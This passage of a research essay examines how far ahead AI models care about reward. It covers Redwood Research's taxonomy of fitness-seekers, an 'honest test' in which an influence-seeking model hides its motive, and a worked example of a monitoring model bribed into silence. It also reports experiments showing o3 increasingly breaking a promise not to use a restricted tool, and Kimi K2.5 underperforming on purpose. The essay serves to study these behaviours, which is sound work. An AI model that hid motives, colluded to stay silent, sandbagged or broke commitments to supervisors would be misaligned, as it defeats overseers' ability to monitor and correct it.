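The episode is a further possible limit. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects arguments about why an AI might look further ahead than its designers meant, uses the term *episodic myopia* for a model that cares only about what happens in the current training episode. The essay treats this as the usual expectation, because training doesn't reward a model for outcomes outside its episode. Three tasks would separate the possibilities:

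| Does the agent's choice take the result into account? | Limit of forty actions | Limit of three weeks | Limit of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, scored after 90 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opening message of a 400-message negotiation in one afternoon, scored that evening | No | Yes | Yes |
| A note that helps tomorrow's run, which has its own reward | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer could include such tasks in training. The 400-message afternoon is easy to add, but the 90-day email is slow. The note distinguishes the policies only if runs can affect one another during training.

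A model can't learn a horizon in days directly from how long the trainer waits for an outcome, because the update doesn't depend on the wait. It can pick up a sense of time only from dates and events in its text, or from what it knows about how developers train models. For example, a forecasting question that has already resolved can be scored within seconds, yet it can teach the model that an event 90 days ahead affects its score. In one sense this trains patience, but a model that recognises the question as an old one might learn to make an effort only on questions whose answers somebody already has.

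### Return, reward and influence

If a model does come to aim at reward, it also matters which reward. Redwood Research describes a family of *fitness-seekers*, models that aim at doing well by whatever standard selects them, and distinguishes three types:

| Type | What it tries to increase | How far that reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker of return on the action | The return that reinforces its present action | One action and the rewards credited to it |
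| Seeker of reward on the episode | The reward that the episode's actions share | All actions in the episode |
| Seeker of influence in deployment | Its chance of shaping what the model does once it is in use | As long as developers keep selecting and using the model |

Most language-model training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, so a model that seeks return behaves identically to one that seeks episode reward. Training can separate the two by attaching approval to individual actions, as *MONA* does, though Redwood Research stresses that this need not produce a model that seeks return. It might instead produce a mix of other drives.

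Return can also differ from what training strengthens. PPO limits how far one update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return adds no further reinforcement. For a simplified example, suppose the baseline is 0 and the trainer caps returns at 1. A safe action always returns 0.3, and a gamble returns 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher average return, 0.5, but with the cap it averages 0.1. Training therefore favours the safe action, even though a model that maximises return would take the gamble. Redwood Research suggests that this difference could select for models that seek influence over their own later behaviour. It could equally produce a model that still seeks return but is indifferent to very large returns.

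An *honest test* would reveal more about how many episodes ahead a model cares about. Developers truthfully offer the model control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. The model understands that if it does, they may decide not to release it. A model that cares only about the current episode loses nothing if it isn't released, so it takes the reward, whereas a model that seeks influence gives up the reward and hides its motive.

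The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks the model may well not believe it. Training against bad results could make the problem worse by teaching the model to distrust the test or by favouring models that look beyond the episode. A developer who kept only the models that declined the reward would be selecting for honesty, disbelief in the offer and long-term ambition.

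Real motives are also likely to be mixed, and a mixture can hide a long horizon. A model that gives 99% of its weight to reward on the episode and 1% to some long-term aim behaves like a pure reward-seeker when offered a large reward now. But if two actions earn the same reward and one of them would weaken the safety checks on next year's model, the long-term aim determines which one it chooses, because wanting reward on the episode gives it no reason to prefer either outcome afterwards.

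### One action, but a patient model

The type of model that seeks return on a single action doesn't plan beyond that action, but it may still act for a reward that is settled much later, since its return can change for as long as the trainer can revise it. If developers edit rewards months after the fact, as Cotra expects, such a model could choose an action now based on how its reward would be corrected months later, without planning any later action of its own.

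Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that many fitness-seekers will also be myopic in calendar time, because their success in training depended only on fairly immediate consequences. They would then have little reason to sabotage the safety of models that don't yet exist. The inference to myopia is plausible for a model that has only done quick tasks, but weaker where developers routinely reward results that come in late.

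A model that gives more weight to distant rewards is easier to sway with promises. Suppose a monitoring model has a single decision to make. It can report a suspicious action and earn 0.4 today, or stay silent and earn nothing today. An outsider promises it a reward of 10 in a year's time for silence, and the model's estimate of the chance that the outsider will be able to deliver is 5%. Silence is worth 0.5 on average to a model that doesn't discount by time, so that model stays silent. Silence is worth only about 0.013 to a model that discounts by 1% a day, so that model reports the action.

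Anyone who controlled the training system could keep such a promise with very little effort. Redwood Research thinks it possible, though quite uncertain, that a model would respond even without hearing a promise, by guessing who will hold power later and what they would reward. A patient fitness-seeker might then act much like a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training as a means to a long-term goal. One precaution is to delete the records of a monitor's run so that nobody can train on it later, although a future controller might find other ways to reward the monitor.

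Redwood Research sees value in using long-term measurements in training, since a fitness-seeker works only towards what somebody measures. But it advises against making them the majority of a model's incentives, because they could make the model more responsive to promises from people other than its developers. These arguments concern idealised models, and how strongly a real one would respond is an open empirical question.

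### A chain of monthly forecasts

A model with a short horizon in days also creates a more ordinary problem. Arun imagines a forecasting model, Requiem, that is excellent at one-week and two-week forecasts and good at one-month ones. On 7 August 2032, a user asks it who will win the presidential election on 7 November. Its answer looks more polished than its short-range forecasts but is worse, even on intermediate questions it should have handled well.

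During training, Requiem's reward depended on real outcomes only for events that resolved within about a month. For later events, a reward model scored the answer immediately. Requiem therefore learned to make accurate forecasts up to a month ahead, but for anything later it learned to write answers that the reward model would score highly. It may have been able to forecast the election well, but its training did not reward accuracy on events that far ahead.

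Arun's proposal, *recursive forecasting*, divides the wait into months:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts the forecast it will give on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts the forecast it will give on 7 October. The trainer scores the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and the trainer scores the September answer.
4. On 7 November, the trainer scores the October forecast against the result.

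If $p$ is the forecast probability that a given candidate wins and the trainer uses squared error, the best answer at each date is the average of what the model expects to say next:

$$p_{\text{Aug}} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{Sep}}], \qquad p_{\text{Sep}} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{Oct}}], \qquad p_{\text{Oct}} = P(\text{win})$$

Each expectation uses the information available on its date. Averaging over everything the model might learn in September and October makes the best August answer the probability of a win given the information available in August. If the model could predict a mistake in its September forecast, it should also predict that it will avoid that mistake in September, because that forecast earns its own reward.

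This closely resembles the update in temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the August forecast, $V(s')$ is the September one, $r$ is 0 until the election and γ is 1. Suppose the forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%, the candidate wins, and α is 0.5. The corrected estimates are 65%, 75% and 90%. The August estimate moves only halfway towards September's, so the win affects it gradually, over many questions. In Arun's view, temporal-difference learning usually builds a skill, whereas recursive forecasting is meant to draw out a skill the model already has, and might do so before any training if the model believes what it is told about the scoring.

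The scheme makes each delay shorter by making the model's own later forecasts part of the task:

| Forecast | Wall-clock delay | Chain length |
|---|---|---|
| August, scored directly on the election | Three months | 0 |
| August, scored on the September forecast | One month | 1 |
| September, scored on the October forecast | One month | 1 |
| October, scored on the election | One month | 0 |

The August forecast has a chain length of 1, not 2, because the trainer settles that forecast's reward before the model makes its October forecast. Still, the truth can influence August forecasts only through two later answers.

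That is a good trade for a model whose concern stops after a month, but it brings little benefit for a model whose limit is in actions or episodes. A direct three-month forecast is a single action with its own reward, so such a model would try to get it right as long as it expected the trainer to check. Using the chain instead would only add more ways for the forecast to go wrong.

One of these is bias. Suppose the model is biased towards optimistic forecasts, so that at each step it maximises its expected score plus a bonus of $0.1p$. If an unbiased prediction of the next answer would be $q$, it reports $q + 0.05$. The forecasts for October, September and August are then too high by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points respectively. Arun notes that such a bias can grow exponentially with a logarithmic score. Training should reduce the bias, because every step produces an error the trainer can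 see. Lack of skill does less damage. If the model can't read the polls, the resulting error enters once, in the October forecast, and earlier answers only anticipate it.

The method needs the real result at the end, because without it a forecasting model that answered 50% every month would agree with itself perfectly and earn full marks. The final measurement also has to be sound. In one of Arun's examples, developers ask which technique for auditing AI systems will prove most effective, and judge each technique by how well it catches misbehaviour in test models they have built. The forecaster then has an incentive to recommend whatever does well on the test models, even if it would miss real misbehaviour. If the forecaster expects other AIs to have seized the reward system by the end date, it also has an incentive to give the forecasts those AIs would reward. Arun therefore recommends the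 method mainly for events that should resolve well before any such loss of control.

He also warns against training a second model to get favorable forecasts, since that model could learn to tamper with the measurements behind them. Finally, the forecaster has to expect the monthly scoring to take place. If it treats the situation as a possible test, it may go back to giving impressive answers.

### Whether long episodes create longer goals

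Requiem's horizon was shorter than its users wanted. Training on long episodes could cause the opposite problem, a model whose goals extend beyond any episode. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make this at least somewhat more likely.

His most concrete reason concerns habits of thought. If a model's goals are a messy collection of heuristics, beliefs and patterns of attention, a long-term schemer needs many of these to point towards the future. A model trained on month-long episodes will have had more practice reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better. More speculatively, it may also spend more time thinking about things beyond the episode, and so have more chances to become attached to them.

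Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to generalise to caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify it. He doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month", so even if an unlimited goal is simpler than a limited one, that wouldn't clearly explain why a model would be more likely to drop the longer limit.

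In his view, the most basic argument against this is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode. If a goal beyond the episode ever leads the model to sacrifice reward within it, training penalises that goal. The argument applies to five-minute and year-long episodes alike.

The penalty's effect depends on how often the goals conflict. Suppose a goal that extends beyond the episode reduces the model's reward by 0.2, but only in one episode out of a hundred. The average loss is 0.002 per episode, a twenty-fifth of the difference between the sales agent's two original wordings, and noise could hide it for a long time. But a model that pursues reward during training to protect its long-term goal loses no reward by having that goal. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect training to remove long-term goals that often reduce reward, but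 much less reason to expect it to remove those that rarely do or that the model carefully hides.

Carlsmith's argument from habit applies to some kinds of wait more than others. It shouldn't apply to a reporting lag, which gives the agent no practice at anticipating the future. Scoring the agent on orders that still stand gives it practice at predicting what customers will do, and a month-long negotiation also gives it practice at predicting its own replies.

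Short episodes can still produce a long horizon, since a trainer can reward actions for their predicted results. Carlsmith points out that the horizon then extends only as far as the evaluator looks ahead.

A developer can also enlarge the episode by accident. If a company keeps training a model during deployment and rewards each action for its contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may treat the deployment as one episode. Redwood Research warns that the model might then cooperate across all its actions to subvert its developers' control, whereas separately rewarded runs would have had conflicting interests.

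Two mechanisms, both conjectural, might lengthen a model's horizon even without further training. Redwood Research suspects that when a model reflects on mixed motives, it tends to favor the long-term ones, because wanting reward today gives it no reason to preserve that want. A model that seeks influence could also become more ambitious once it is safely in use, because it already has the near-term influence it wanted and has little left to gain except later influence. If so, a model with a short horizon at release could have a longer one after months of work with shared notes and memory.

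### Testing whom a model tries to please

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether real training produces reward-seekers. A well-behaved model and a reward-seeker act alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

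The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact. They chose this rather than simply describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. For each belief about one party's preference, they generated about 4,600 documents. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just imitate an example.

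Their early attempts with one party at a time failed. Told that the grader liked a certain style of code, a model might adopt it because it inferred that users liked it too. The researchers solved this by putting two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

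$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the rate of style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial choices with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for each version. The team then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to widen during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

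The researchers also tested a more serious case than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

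A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern on a task about falsifying regulatory records. It also describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

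This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning made one lineage of models more sensitive to what they believed a grader rewards, but it doesn't show which of Redwood Research's types those models belong to. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, says the results fit both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to achieve something later. It proposes telling the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about what pleasing the grader leads to, such as whether graders have any power over the model's supposed long-term goal. None of its eleven problems concerns the timing of reward.

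### Adapting the test to time

Højmark and colleagues note that their method could measure other dispositions, and it looks well suited to this one. Suppose a model writes one short program, and half of its reward comes from a grader that evening and half from a review three months later. One copy learns that the evening grader rewards single quotation marks and the later review rewards double. Another copy learns the reverse. If both copies use the marks that the evening grader rewards, the model gives less weight to the later reward, even though neither score depends on any further action.

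A gap of zero could mean that the model weighs the two scores equally or that it recalls neither. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need a further comparison in which only the late review affects reward and users want the opposite of what it rewards. Another pair of copies could learn that the second score comes the same evening, but after forty more exchanges. A model has a horizon in days if it discounts the three-month review but not the forty exchanges, and a horizon in actions if it does the reverse. To test whether the horizon stops at the end of the episode, the documents could say that the second score goes to a different run.

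Beliefs about time may be hard to instil. The team once used the method to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well. Mistaking a future event for a past one in this way would ruin a test of timing. The follow-up also acknowledges that the team never broadly compared the models before and after this fine-tuning, so it can't rule out unintended changes in behaviour.

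A questionnaire would be easier but less informative. A model that prefers $110 next month to $100 today may be repeating sensible human advice about money, and money isn't what reinforces it. Asking the same questions before and after training could show whether the answers had shifted, but not whether the model gives less weight to its own reward when that reward is delayed.

To learn what causes a long horizon, an experimenter would have to give such a test to models whose training differed only in delay or only in chain length. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewards but not when the reward arrives, and neither *MONA* nor *FutureWorld* compared different waits. These experiments do not test whether a model becomes more patient when the reward for a single action arrives three months later, or when it is trained on long chains of actions that finish within an afternoon.
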